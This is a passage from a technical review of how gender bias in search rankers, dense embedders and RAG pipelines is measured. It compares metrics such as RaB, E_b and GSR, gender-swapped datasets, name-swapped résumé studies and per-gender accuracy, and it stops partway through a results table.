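Even these values are hard to generalize to typical searches, because Rekabsaz and Schedl chose queries with extreme results. For each of the seven rankers, they sorted the queries by RaB and took the 500 with the most male results and the 500 with the most female ones. Removing duplicates left 3,924 queries, from which crowd workers selected the non-gendered ones. Comparisons between rankers are more reliable, because all of them ran on the same queries and the same collection.

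The BERT models in the study were cross-encoders that only reranked the 200 passages BM25 had already retrieved, so the study does not compare BM25 with dense retrievers. Its results therefore apply to the reranking stage of a RAG system. An embedder that searches the whole index might do better or worse.

Rekabsaz and Schedl trained each of the four older neural rankers twice, once from random word vectors and once from GloVe, a published set of vectors pretrained on large amounts of text. Starting from GloVe raised the male lean or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 comparisons. The design and training data stayed the same, so this is evidence that pretrained vectors can carry a gender skew into a ranking. But the 53 include cases with no change, so the pattern may be weaker than it looks.

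### A reversal in the follow-up study

A year later, Rekabsaz and colleagues found the opposite order for BM25 and BERT. Two researchers reviewed the 1,765 queries and kept 215 where they agreed a gender skew would be socially harmful. They did the same with queries from TREC 2019, a standard retrieval test, and kept 30. The table shows normalized fairness scores for the top ten passages. Higher scores are fairer.

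| | 215 MS MARCO queries | 30 TREC queries |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection, random order | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| BM25's top 200, random order | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| BM25 | 0.786 | 0.984 |
| BERT, two layers | 0.852 | 0.967 |
| BERT, four layers | 0.854 | 0.974 |

On the 215 queries, BM25 was less fair than both BERT models, which were again cross-encoders but much smaller than those of 2020. Rekabsaz and colleagues attributed BM25's low score to noisier results. The difference between the measures may also explain the reversal. If BM25 returned strongly male passages for some queries and strongly female passages for others, they would cancel out in RaB, but both would lower the fairness score.

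On the 30 TREC queries, BM25 scored slightly higher than the other rankers, and all of them scored close to the maximum. The MS MARCO queries derive from a pool that Rekabsaz and Schedl selected for its gendered results, whereas the TREC queries come from a small general-purpose set. Much of the bias in the first column may therefore reflect how the researchers selected the queries.

Every ranker scored below the random order of BM25's top 200 on the 215 queries, which suggests that ranking itself adds a skew. Because a random order ignores relevance, the gap could also arise if relevant passages use more gendered words than the rest. Rekabsaz and colleagues checked this by moving the passages that human judges had marked as relevant to the top of each list. BM25's score rose from 0.786 to 0.809 and the BERT scores rose by 0.006, so the relevant passages don't seem to be responsible for the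 gap.

### Two datasets for dense retrievers

Later work moved to dense retrievers. *Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization* (2022) used DPR, which has one BERT-type encoder for questions and another for passages. It avoided cross-encoders partly because they join the question and passage, which leaves the gender label unclear when the two are about different genders. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, call gender bias in dense retrievers well documented, citing findings that these models often score male versions of a document above female or neutral versions. This is a different test from counting how many results are about each gender.

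For RAG, the most useful counts come from two datasets of open questions. Kim and colleagues built the first, GenderBias-QA. They told GPT-4o to write broad questions on topics such as astronomy, dance and military history without asking for a specific gender, then removed by hand any question that did not have both male and female answers. This left 172 questions for training and 145 for testing. The test corpus is Natural Questions, a collection of Wikipedia passages. GTE-base, a BERT-type embedder with 109 million parameters, had an E_b of −0.25 on this corpus, which reflects a skew toward men in the first result. Most of the top eight documents were also about men.

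Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built the second dataset without using a language model as judge, because the model might be biased. They started from Pantheon, a database of famous people with their occupations and genders, and used the first paragraph of each person's Wikipedia article as the document. They checked each gender label against Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, and dropped anyone whose labels were missing or inconsistent. They also removed occupations in sports, those with negative connotations such as "extremist", and those with fewer than five women or fewer than five men.

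The resulting corpus has 73,817 short biographies in 55 occupations, 18,774 of women and 55,043 of men. Four templates, including "Name a person known for working as a {occupation}", produce 220 questions. With GTE-base as the embedder, the top document was about a man for 198 questions and about a woman for 22, which gives an E_b of (22 − 198)/220 = −0.80.

### Choosing a baseline

The corpus leans heavily male, which may explain part of the seemingly extreme E_b of −0.80. How much of the score comes from the encoder depends on what an unbiased encoder would have scored, and there are several candidates for that baseline.

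A baseline of zero, meaning equal numbers of women and men, is right for asking whether users see a balanced set of people. Zhao and colleagues use it for that purpose in their later work on reranking, and note that equal frequencies are a target for their particular questions, not a rule for all questions. Zero is a poor baseline for judging the encoder, because even an unbiased encoder would return mostly documents about men from this corpus.

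Another option is to use the share of women and men in the whole corpus. Applying the E_b formula to all 73,817 biographies gives −0.491. This is closer to what is needed, but it weights each occupation by its number of people. Politicians make up about a quarter of the corpus but account for only 4 of the 220 questions.

A better baseline is random choice among only the documents that could answer each question. For a question about an engineer, these are the 379 documents about engineers, of which 12 are about women, so the baseline is −0.94. For a question about a model, 293 of the documents are about women and 11 are about men, so the baseline is +0.93. The average over all 55 occupations is about −0.55.

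| Baseline | Expected E_b | Observed minus expected | What the difference can include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0 | −0.80 | corpus, mix of questions, wording of the biographies, encoder |
| All biographies | −0.49 | −0.31 | mix of questions, wording of the biographies, encoder |
| Biographies in the right occupation | −0.55 | −0.25 | wording of the biographies, encoder |

Under the last baseline, an encoder choosing at random among people in the right occupation would return a woman for about 49 of the 220 questions. GTE-base returned a woman for 22, a shortfall that is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if all four versions of each question always retrieved the same biography, leaving only 55 independent results, the shortfall would be about 2.5 standard deviations.

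So more than two-thirds of the −0.80 reflects who is in the corpus. The remaining −0.25 is an upper estimate of the encoder's contribution if the biographies of women and men match the questions equally well, but they may not. Many Wikipedia biographies of women say "actress" where the question says "actor", and one of the 55 occupations is "nobleman". *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (Fabris, Purpura and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that Wikipedia articles about women are more likely to mention marriage. If the opening paragraph of a woman's biography has more about her family and less about her physics, an encoder with no gender associations could still rank it lower for a question about physicists, and the skew would then come from the text.

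A corpus with equal numbers of documents about men and women avoids some of this problem. To compare versions of their embedder, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write four documents for each question, two about men and two about women, all public figures who fit the question. On this validation corpus, the original GTE-base had an E_b of −0.52. If each retrieved document was about only one gender, the top document was about a man for 76% of the questions and about a woman for 24%. With around 150 questions, sampling error is roughly 0.14 in either direction, so the lean toward men is much too large to be chance.

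Neither the number of documents about each gender nor a shortage of women who fit the question can explain this result. That makes it the best evidence here that the encoder itself is biased toward men, but it isn't conclusive, because the documents differ in more than gender. GPT-4o may have picked better-known men than women, or described the men in words closer to those of the question. Running BM25 on the same corpus would have helped to show whether shared words were responsible, but Kim and colleagues did not do this. A stricter test would change only the gendered words in each document.

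Scores from different corpora are also not comparable. The embedder that scored −0.52 scored −0.25 on Natural Questions, which Kim and colleagues did not try to balance for that test. The scores probably differ because some of the Wikipedia passages are about nobody in particular, or about both women and men. These passages count as zero and pull the score toward zero. An E_b closer to zero can therefore mean that the system retrieves fewer documents about individuals, with no change in how it treats women and men.

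### When opposite stereotypes cancel

RaB and E_b average signed results, so opposite skews cancel out. Suppose a system returns only passages about women for "nurse" and only passages about men for "engineer". Its RaB values are −1 and +1, which average to 0. A system that returned an even mix for both queries would also score 0, even though only the first system reproduces the two stereotypes. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that their averages ignore how the scores are spread across queries.

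Averaging the absolute values would give 1 for the first system and 0 for the second. This distinguishes the two systems but discards the direction of the bias, so a system that returned only men for "nurse" and only women for "engineer" would also score 1. It also fails when only the top document is scored, because a document about one person always has an absolute value of 1.

Fabris and colleagues designed Gender Stereotype Reinforcement (GSR) to measure the pattern itself. It asks whether questions that lean female get results that lean female, and likewise for male. The calculation has four steps:

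1. Score each word by its position along the gender direction in a set of word vectors, using the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Positive values lean female: "sister" scores 0.31 and "brother" −0.22.
2. Average the scores of the words in the query, leaving out common words such as "the", to get the query's lean, g(q).
3. Do the same for each retrieved document, also leaving out any words from the query, and combine the documents into one score for the ranked list, g(L). The weights fall with rank in the same way as in the normalized fairness score.
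4. Plot g(L) against g(q) for all queries and fit a straight line.

GSR is the slope of that line:

$$\text{GSR} = \frac{\sum_{q}\big(g(q)-\bar{g}_Q\big)\big(g(L_q)-\bar{g}_L\big)}{\sum_{q}\big(g(q)-\bar{g}_Q\big)^2}$$

The barred terms are averages over all queries. Suppose the query "nurse" has a lean of 0.3 and its results have a lean of 0.05, while "engineer" has a lean of −0.2 and its results have a lean of −0.05. The results' average lean is 0, but the slope is (0.05 + 0.05)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. If the two sets of results were swapped, the slope would be −0.2.

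Fabris and colleagues first tried the measure on artificial documents such as "The man is an electrician" and "The woman is an electrician", for 20 occupations with large gender gaps. The score was 1.61 for a search system that always returned the stereotypical sentence, 0 for one that returned both, and −1.61 for one that always returned the counter-stereotypical sentence.

Another test used sentences that mentioned traits but not men or women, such as "The plumber is hardworking". A system that paired male-dominated jobs with traits such as drive, and female-dominated jobs with traits such as warmth, scored 0.16. RaB would miss this bias because the sentences contain no gendered words. GSR can detect it because it uses word vectors to decide what counts as gendered, but the vectors are sometimes wrong. In a real collection, "child labor" ranked among the ten most female queries, apparently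 because "labor" also refers to childbirth.

### GSR in lexical, word-vector and neural systems

The real collection was Robust04, which has about 528,000 news documents, 249 queries, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Fabris and colleagues used these judgments to construct a baseline, an ideal search engine that returns only relevant documents. This baseline had a positive GSR, while random retrieval scored close to zero. They regard a system as reinforcing stereotypes only if it scores above the baseline.

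Fabris and colleagues compared three groups of systems. The lexical ones, including BM25, scored close to the ideal engine. The word-vector systems scored higher. The simplest of these averages the vectors of the words in each text and ranks documents by cosine similarity to the query. The two neural rankers, DRMM and MatchPyramid, start from the same word vectors but learn from examples how to use them. They scored lower than the word-vector systems, and the researchers suggest that training reduced the importance of the gender direction.

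The simplest word-vector system is the closest of these to the dense retriever in a RAG system, since it uses mean pooling and compares the results by cosine similarity. Its high score supports the idea that ranking by similarity passes a gender association on to the results. Unlike this system, BERT-type embedders also go through contrastive training. The neural rankers' lower scores suggest that such training might weaken the effect, but this is a guess because the study did not include a BERT-type embedder.

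The result is also partly circular, because GSR measures gender with word vectors trained on Google News, and several of the systems use the same vectors for ranking. Those systems rank documents higher when they are close to the query in every direction, including the one GSR measures. But a system built on FastText, a different set of word vectors, also scored above the lexical systems, so the shared vectors can't fully explain the result.

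The order of the systems differs from both MS MARCO studies. BM25 leaned less male than the neural rankers in 2020, was less fair than they were on the 215 queries in 2021, and was close to ideal on GSR. These findings are compatible because the measures use different criteria, namely equal numbers of male and female passages, passages without a gender lean, and results that are no more stereotyped than the relevant documents. A claim that one retriever is more biased than another is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure.

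### When a skew is correct

A search for the earliest symptoms of pregnancy should return passages mostly about women. RaB would be strongly negative for this query, and the normalized fairness score would be 0 for any passage that repeatedly used "woman" and "her" and contained no male words. A retriever could improve both scores by replacing useful passages with ones about expectant fathers, but this would make the answers worse.

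Rekabsaz and Schedl avoided the problem by reporting results only for queries that their crowd workers classed as non-gendered. This excluded "earliest pregnancy symptoms" and "who was oprah winfrey", which the workers classed as female. The approach works when a query clearly implies a gender, but many queries are less clear-cut. The follow-up study included "when do babies start eating whole foods" among its 215 queries because results that mention only mothers would support the norm that women do the caring. Someone else might see those results as an accurate picture of what parenting websites publish.

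Using relevant documents as the baseline accounts for the pregnancy query without anyone having to classify it, because the documents relevant to it are about women. The gender information that helps an encoder find these documents is hard to separate from relevance. Chen and colleagues traced the gender signal in dense retrievers to a small set of attention heads, the components that let tokens use information from one another, and found that these heads also help to match the words of the question. The same parts of an encoder may therefore produce both the correct skew for pregnancy and an unwanted one for astronomers.

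However, relevant documents can be skewed in ways that people might not want to accept as a standard. Fabris and colleagues examined a document that judges had marked as relevant to "in vitro fertilization", one of the most female-leaning queries in Robust04. The document focused on women, although male infertility is also a common reason for the treatment, and the researchers thought it echoed old gender roles in how it presented involuntary childlessness. A retriever that returned only documents like this one would match the baseline and be judged unbiased.

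## Ranking changes when only the gender words change

A gender-swapped pair is two texts that are identical except for their gendered words or names, such as an article about what enables men to become CEOs and the same article with "women" in place of "men". If an embedder scores the two versions differently, the swapped words must be the cause. Counts of retrieved documents can't isolate the effect of gender this way, because the documents also differ in other respects.

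For a question q, a male version d_m and a female version d_f, the score gap is:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q,d_m) - s(q,d_f)$$

A positive gap means the male version scores higher. The corpus cannot affect this gap, because a dense retriever scores each document separately, so a collection with three times as many biographies of men as of women gives the same gap as a balanced one. For BM25, the gap is exactly zero if each swap replaces one word with another and the question contains neither, because both versions then have the same length and the same matching words.

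A score gap changes a larger share of the top k results when the documents' scores are close together and when k is small. Suppose a swap lowers a document's score by 0.01, and the documents ranked just below it are 0.005 apart. The document falls about two places. If each document in the top 5 would fall two places when swapped on its own, the fourth and fifth would drop out, or 40% of the results. With a cutoff of 100, only the last two would drop out, or 2%.

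### The Grep-BiasIR dataset

*Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) is the main public collection of gender-swapped documents for search. It includes 118 questions that mention no gender but touch on gender stereotypes, grouped into seven categories.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 14 | what is considered plus size |
| Child care | 14 | how to make newborn smile |
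| Cognitive capabilities | 12 | what is the IQ of a gifted person |
| Domestic work | 15 | appreciation of cooking and cleaning |
| Career | 20 | how to become ceo |
| Physical capabilities | 19 | best athletes of all time |
| Sex and relationships | 23 | dependency in relationships |

(The categories add up to 117, which is the total that *Towards Fair Rankings* gives.)

Each question has one relevant and one non-relevant document, each in a male, a female and a neutral version, for a total of 708 documents. The relevant texts come from Google results, and the non-relevant ones come from the same results or from the researchers. Krieg and colleagues made the versions by replacing words such as "men", "father" and "he" with "women", "mother" and "she", or with neutral words such as "people", "parent" and "their". For "how to become ceo", the relevant document is a short text on how CEOs come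 to accept their ambition, and the non-relevant one is about work-life balance in the construction industry.

Two postdoctoral researchers reviewed the items for quality and marked the stereotype they expected for each question, such as female for "how to easily clean at home". If they disagreed, they left the stereotype unspecified. These labels make it possible to check whether a retriever's gaps follow stereotypes or favor the same gender on every topic.

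Krieg and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small, covers only two genders, and that the women who wrote and reviewed it share a Western background. Some of the questions, such as "healthy body fat percentage" and "us navy hair regulations", also have answers that depend on sex, so swapping the gender words can make a true text false.

### Scores from five small retrievers

Chen and colleagues edited some of the dataset's texts so that all versions of a document had the same number of tokens, for instance by writing "adult hair loss" in a neutral version to match "male hair loss". They then ran the dataset through five BERT-type retrievers, three with CLS pooling and two with mean pooling, and subtracted the neutral version's score from the scores of the male and female versions.

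Many documents scored about the same in all three versions. Where the scores differed, the gendered versions tended to score below the neutral one, and the male version tended to score above the female one. All five models showed this pattern.

The preference for neutral versions may not be a bias. Someone who asks how to become a CEO is asking about people in general, so a text about what enables women to become CEOs, or one about men, covers less of the question. The preference for male over female versions is harder to defend, because nothing in the question justifies it.

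The male-female gap is also smaller than the effect of adding a gendered word. Across documents, the neutral-to-male and neutral-to-female changes had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89, so most of that effect is the same for both genders. If the two changes vary equally, the male-female gap has about half the standard deviation of either change.

Chen and colleagues compared scores and did not place the documents in a larger corpus, so their results don't show how many rankings would change. None of the five models is a decoder-based embedder.

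### Tracing the gap through the network

The main aim of the study was to find where in the model the gap arises. A BERT-type encoder keeps a running vector for each token and updates it in every layer. Attention heads do part of this updating. Chen and colleagues used activation patching, a method that transplants internal values from one run of the model to another:

1. Run the lower-scoring version of a document and record its score.
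2. Run the higher-scoring version and store the values at each point inside the model.
3. Run the lower-scoring version again with the values at one point replaced by the stored ones, and record the new score.
4. Repeat the third step for every other point.

If the score rises, that point carries some of the difference. The size of the effect is:

$$\text{PE} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1 + (s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

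The denominator reduces the influence of pairs whose scores barely differ. These models score by dot product, so gaps can exceed 1. A patch that closes the whole gap has an effect of 3/3.16 = 0.95 when the gap is 3, but only 0.10 when the gap is 0.1. Each comparison runs from the lower to the higher score, whichever gender scores higher, so the method locates sensitivity to gendered words, not a preference for men.

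Only the gendered words and the CLS marker had an effect. The gendered words already had one before the first layer, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal originates in the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token at the start. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the two versions differ only in their gendered words and any difference in score has to enter there. If replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday" changed the score, that difference would also originate in the input embeddings. The finding therefore doesn't establish that the input embeddings contain a stereotype.

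Later layers are more informative, and the results there depend on the pooling method. In a DistilBERT model with CLS pooling, the effect of the gendered words faded through the layers while the effect of the CLS marker grew. The attention heads were apparently moving the gender information into the marker, whose vector becomes the embedding. In a DistilBERT model with mean pooling, the gendered words kept roughly the same effect throughout, and patching the attention output had almost no effect. Mean pooling doesn't need this transfer because the average already includes the gendered words.

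Activation patching measures all the downstream effects of a point in the model. To isolate individual connections, Chen and colleagues used path patching. They gave one component, the sender, its value from the higher-scoring run and stored the resulting value at a later component, the receiver. They then reran the lower-scoring version with only the receiver's value replaced. Working backward from the last layer, they found that a few heads in the last two layers accounted for most of the score gap. In the DistilBERT models, these were five of the 72 heads, and the two strongest were in the final layer. The same heads were involved whether the comparison was male with neutral, female with neutral or male with female. The connections from earlier heads to the final ones were weak, with effects of 0.02 to 0.08.

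In a larger BERT model, the strongest effects were also in the final layer, in heads with the same numbers as DistilBERT's. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, so this probably reflects their common origin, and the agreement between the models is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. MiniLM was the exception, with a weaker effect per head spread over more heads. The most downloaded embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, belongs to the MiniLM family, so the finding that a few heads are responsible may apply less well to popular systems.

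As a check, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over all documents, which removes any information the head contributes about a particular text. The gaps shrank, most of all between male and female versions. This is good evidence that the heads help cause the gaps. Preliminary tests suggested that the layers between the attention steps also contribute.

### When the neutral word is in the question

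Removing the heads' contribution did not shrink the largest gaps between the neutral version and the gendered ones. Chen and colleagues found that the neutral word in those documents often appeared in the question too. For the question "when is a partner too tall?", only the neutral document contains "partner", so it matches the question better and scores higher for a reason unrelated to gender. Without these documents, removing the heads' contribution had a more uniform effect.

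The problem may be fairly common. By one count, about 20 of the 118 published questions contain one of the dataset's neutral words, such as "partner", "parent" or "person". *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the questions as neutral by construction, so that any bias must come from how the system treats the documents rather than from how the question is phrased. This is true for comparisons between male and female versions, since the questions contain no gendered words, but not for comparisons with the neutral versions.

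The same heads also respond to topic words. They gave more attention to words that matched the question when the document was relevant than when it wasn't. The model encodes documents separately from the question, so the question can't affect which words a head attends to. Presumably the head gives weight to words that carry the document's main topic, which a suitable question is likely to contain. If the topic is partners, "partner" is both a gender-neutral word and a topic word, so changing it alters both signals.

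### Résumés with swapped names

Changing names allows a similar test on longer, more realistic documents. In recruitment, the job description is the query and the résumés are the corpus. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each résumé, varying the first name but keeping the surname Williams. The main test used 80 first names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

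The study tested E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which were among the best open embedding models at the time. All three derive from Mistral-7B, a decoder, so the study provides no evidence about BERT-type encoders.

For each job description, Wilson and Caliskan selected the 10% of résumé versions with the highest cosine similarity. They then tested whether the selected versions were split evenly between the groups. Each comparison has 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. The table gives the number of tests with a significant preference.

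| Comparison | Men's names preferred | Women's names preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White names only | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Black names only | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| All names, résumé reduced to name and job title | 14 | 9 | 4 |

The headline result in the first row suggests that the embedders prefer men, but that summary is too simple. Among White names there was little difference, and among Black names the embedders usually preferred women. Wilson and Caliskan do not explain why the combined result points in the opposite direction from the results within each group. Part of the reason might be that each comparison selects its own top 10%, so the cutoffs differ.

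The preferences also did not follow occupational stereotypes. With GritLM, women's names did better for engineers, sales workers and marketing managers, though women hold only about 15% of jobs in the engineering category. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat male as the default in every occupation. If so, WEAT could miss the effect, because it cancels any offset common to all jobs.

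The counts show how consistent a preference is, but not how large. The test also treats every selected version as a separate observation. In the smallest occupation, the pool contained 20 résumés with 80 names each, so the 160 selected versions included many copies of the same few résumés. This repetition makes the significance levels hard to interpret. Yadav had to correct a similar problem in the audit of biographies.

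Shortening the résumé to a name and a job title increased the number of significant gender differences from 17 to 23. In a shorter text, the name is a larger share of what the embedder encodes. A RAG system that embeds small passages might therefore be more sensitive to a name than one that embeds whole documents, at least for the passages that contain it.

### A replication on commercial embedders

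In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach with four commercial embedders for RAG, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They used 525 résumés written by a language model, 1,175 real ones from a public collection, and 154 job postings. They again kept the surname Williams and used 100 first names for each of the same four groups.

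They first applied Wilson and Caliskan's test and found that its result depends heavily on sample size. When they tested each job posting separately, an average of 3.66% showed a significantly uneven split. When they pooled the postings for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.68%. Larger samples make smaller differences significant, so the share of significant tests is a poor measure of an embedder's bias.

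Their own measure, exclusion, asks how many of the top n résumés for a job posting p would drop out if the name changed:

$$\text{exclusion}_n(p) = \frac{\text{number of top-}n\text{ résumés that rank below }n\text{ after the change}}{n}$$

Exclusion is the share of top-ranked résumés that drop out of the top results when the names on them are changed. If two of the top five drop out, exclusion is 40%. When the change of name also changed the gender, exclusion averaged 31.78% for the generated résumés and 25.47% for the real ones across models and cutoffs. The generated résumés resemble one another more, so small changes in score move them further in the ranking.

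Much of the apparent gender effect in those numbers is general instability, in which almost any edit reorders closely matched documents. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced names with others from the same group, such as one White woman's name with another, exclusion was about as high. Changes unrelated to names mattered too. Replacing line breaks with spaces gave an average exclusion of 27.98% on the generated résumés, and with Mistral's embedder it pushed 72.76% of résumés out of the top five.

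If instability were the only cause, changing men's names to women's should push out about as many résumés as changing women's names to men's. A difference between the two directions is therefore better evidence of gender bias than the total. With Mistral's embedder and the top five generated résumés, exclusion was 63.28% when men's names became women's and 27.93% the other way, so the embedder strongly favored men's names. The other three embedders leaned toward women's names. Seshadri and colleagues could not explain why, because the companies do not disclose enough about how they trained the models.

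The gender effect in this hiring pipeline seems to have come from retrieval. When language models summarized the same résumés, changing the gender of the name made almost no measurable difference to the summaries. Such changes do affect language models that make the hiring decision themselves, but mostly in favor of women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen of these models and found that only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favored men, with a rate of yes decisions 1.92 percentage points higher for them. Two showed no gap and the rest favored women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. A pipeline could therefore combine an embedder that favors men with a generator that favors women.

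### Gender words added to the question

A test can also swap the gender words in the question, keep the documents fixed, and compare the two lists that the system retrieves. The study of job titles in languages with grammatical gender used this method.

Software engineers use a related method, metamorphic testing, for systems whose correct output nobody can specify in advance. The tester makes a change that shouldn't matter and checks whether the output stays the same. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Oliveira, Silva and Fontão, 2025) applied this method to RAG, and *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Oliveira, Vergilio and colleagues, 2026) extended the work. Both studies used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the embedder and added 21 demographic terms to the questions, of which three concern gender, ten race, five sexual orientation and three age.

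For each of 100 short texts, the first experiment retrieved four comments from a collection of about 140,000 online comments, some of which human raters had labeled toxic. Adding a gender term changed the number of toxic comments among the four in 27.3% of cases, compared with 29.1% for all 21 terms. Gender did not differ significantly from any other category. The researchers counted "transgender", which had one of the highest rates at about 40%, under sexual orientation. Moving it to gender would raise the gender figure to about 30%.

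The second experiment asked 99 everyday questions, such as what is better today than ten years ago, and retrieved five passages for each from 5,000 Wikipedia articles. Oliveira and colleagues compared the lists A and B, retrieved with and without the added term, by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score is the number of passages in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of five that have three passages in common score 3/7 = 0.43, and lists with two in common score 2/8 = 0.25. The average for gender terms was 0.397, so adding a gender term typically replaced two or three of the five passages. Race terms changed the lists more, with an average of 0.196, and age terms changed them less, with an average of 0.546.

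Jaccard similarity counts a passage as replaced even if the new one says nearly the same thing. The Retriever Robustness Score, which Oliveira and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes content into account. It pairs the k passages in one list with those in the other so that the total distance between their embeddings is as small as possible, then adds the share of labels that differ:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(\mathbf{d},\mathbf{d}')} + H$$

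Here H is the share of positions at which the toxicity labels disagree. If all four pairs have a cosine of 0.82, the average distance is 0.6. If one label in four also differs, H is 0.25 and the score is 0.85. The median score across all 21 terms was 0.97, but the researchers do not report it separately for gender.

An important weakness of these experiments as tests of gender bias is that they compare a question that has a gender term with one that has none, rather than a male version with a female one. Any extra words move a question's embedding, and the researchers did not add unrelated terms as a control. Given Seshadri and colleagues' results with spaces and typing errors, some of the instability probably has nothing to do with demographics. The added words also introduce their own topics. When the term was "Hispanic", a question about wastes of money retrieved passages about Hispanic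 identity. The answer was bad, but the embedder was matching a word in the question, as it is supposed to.

### What swapped pairs leave out

Swapping one word for another can change more than gender. Names also indicate age, class, region and ethnicity, as Seshadri and colleagues note, and some names are far more common than others. Wilson and Caliskan tried to control for frequency by choosing first names according to how often they appear in a large text collection. When they changed the matching rule so that White names were as frequent as Black ones, the overall racial preference reversed. They do not report the same check for gender.

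Their matching also ignored the surname. "John Williams", the name of a famous film composer, appears about 643,000 times in the collection, while "May Williams" appears about 4,500 times. "May" alone is more frequent than "John", but it is also a month and a verb. An embedder might therefore treat the two résumés differently for reasons that have little to do with gender.

Ordinary gendered words have the same problem on a smaller scale. Chen and colleagues found that "maternity" is a single token in their models, while "paternity" is split into several. Vocabularies usually give single tokens to common words, so the swap replaces a common word with a rarer one. Neutral wording can also be rare, since writers seldom refer to a particular nurse or CEO without using "he" or "she". An embedder may handle unusual sentences less well, whether their wording is gendered or neutral. The neutral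 versions still scored highest in Grep-BiasIR, so any penalty for unusual wording there must have been smaller than the advantage of matching a neutral question.

Real collections contain no matched pairs, so the effect of gender could be smaller or larger than swapping gender words would show. It could be smaller because other differences usually matter more. In the résumé study, a résumé from the right occupation scored on average 0.044 higher than one from the wrong occupation, which would outweigh a gap of a few thousandths between names. But real texts also contain many gendered signals at once, and changing the name leaves the others in place, so the effect could be larger. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's used "repaired" and "competed". When Seshadri and colleagues added awards, clubs and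 volunteering that suited the new name, exclusion rose by a further 8 to 9 percentage points, though part of that increase may come from changing more of the text.

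## Unequal retrieval quality for questions about women and men

Retrieval quality is unequal when a system finds worse evidence, or answers less accurately, if the question or its correct answer concerns one gender rather than the other. A system can work worse for questions about women even when it retrieves as many documents about women as about men. RaB and E_b can't detect this because they measure only which gender the documents are about, not whether the documents help answer the question.

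Suppose two systems each receive one question about a particular woman and one about a particular man, and retrieve two biographies per question.

| System | Question about | Biographies retrieved | Right one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the woman | a different woman, a man | no |
| A | the man | the right man, a woman | yes |
| B | the woman | the right woman, a man | yes |
| B | the man | the right man, another man | yes |

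System A retrieves two biographies of women and two of men, so its RaB is 0, but it finds nothing useful for the question about the woman. System B has a RaB of 0.5 because three of its four biographies are about men, yet it works equally well for both questions.

Researchers measure retrieval quality by computing standard scores, such as mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and recall@k, separately for questions about women and men. Recall@k is the share of the relevant documents that appear in the top k results. System A has a recall@2 of 0 for the woman and 1 for the man.

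### Accuracy and what retrieval adds to it

A gap in the answers may already exist before the system retrieves anything. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, therefore define two standards. Equitable accuracy means that the RAG system is equally accurate for every group of questions. Equitable accuracy improvement means that adding retrieval changes accuracy by the same amount for every group. For women and men, with AC as the average accuracy, this is:

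$$\text{AC}_{\text{RAG}}(\text{women}) - \text{AC}_{\text{LLM}}(\text{women}) = \text{AC}_{\text{RAG}}(\text{men}) - \text{AC}_{\text{LLM}}(\text{men})$$

If retrieval raises accuracy from 40% to 55% on questions about women and from 60% to 75% on questions about men, both improve by 15 percentage points, but the 20-point gap between them remains.

Dehghan and McDonald also define three quantities to help locate the cause of a gap. Group exposure is the average number of a group's documents in the top-k. Group utility is how much those documents improve the answer when the generator is given one at a time. A document that raises the answer's score from 0.40 to 0.55 has a utility of 0.15. One that lowers the score has a utility of 0, so group utility doesn't capture harm. Group attribution is the number of the group's documents that a separate language model classifies as supporting the final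 answer. Low exposure suggests that the gap comes from the retriever or the corpus, while low attribution despite normal exposure suggests that it comes from the generator.

The experiments group texts by popularity, topic age, article age and alphabetical order. The definitions also work for gender, but the experiments don't test it.

### Questions with a known right answer

In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) directly tested accuracy by gender. They used the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track, which tests retrieval of Wikipedia articles relevant to a WikiProject (a subject area that volunteer editors maintain). Each question names a subject, one woman and one man, and asks who is relevant to the subject. The options are the woman, the man, "Both", "Neither" and "Insufficient information to decide".

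The questions come in four versions, in which both people are relevant, only the woman is, only the man is, or neither is. When both are relevant, naming either one or answering "Both" counts as correct. Each version has 4,800 questions, covering 48 subjects with 100 pairs of people per subject.

The main system retrieved five passages from Wikipedia with E5-base, a BERT-type embedder, and generated answers with Llama 3 8B. The table shows accuracy on the two versions that have only one correct person. Besides plain RAG, it includes four variants that change when the system retrieves or what it does with the passages.

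| System | Right answer is a woman | Right answer is a man | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.5% | 47.9% | +0.6 |
| Plain RAG | 44.2% | 48.0% | −3.8 |
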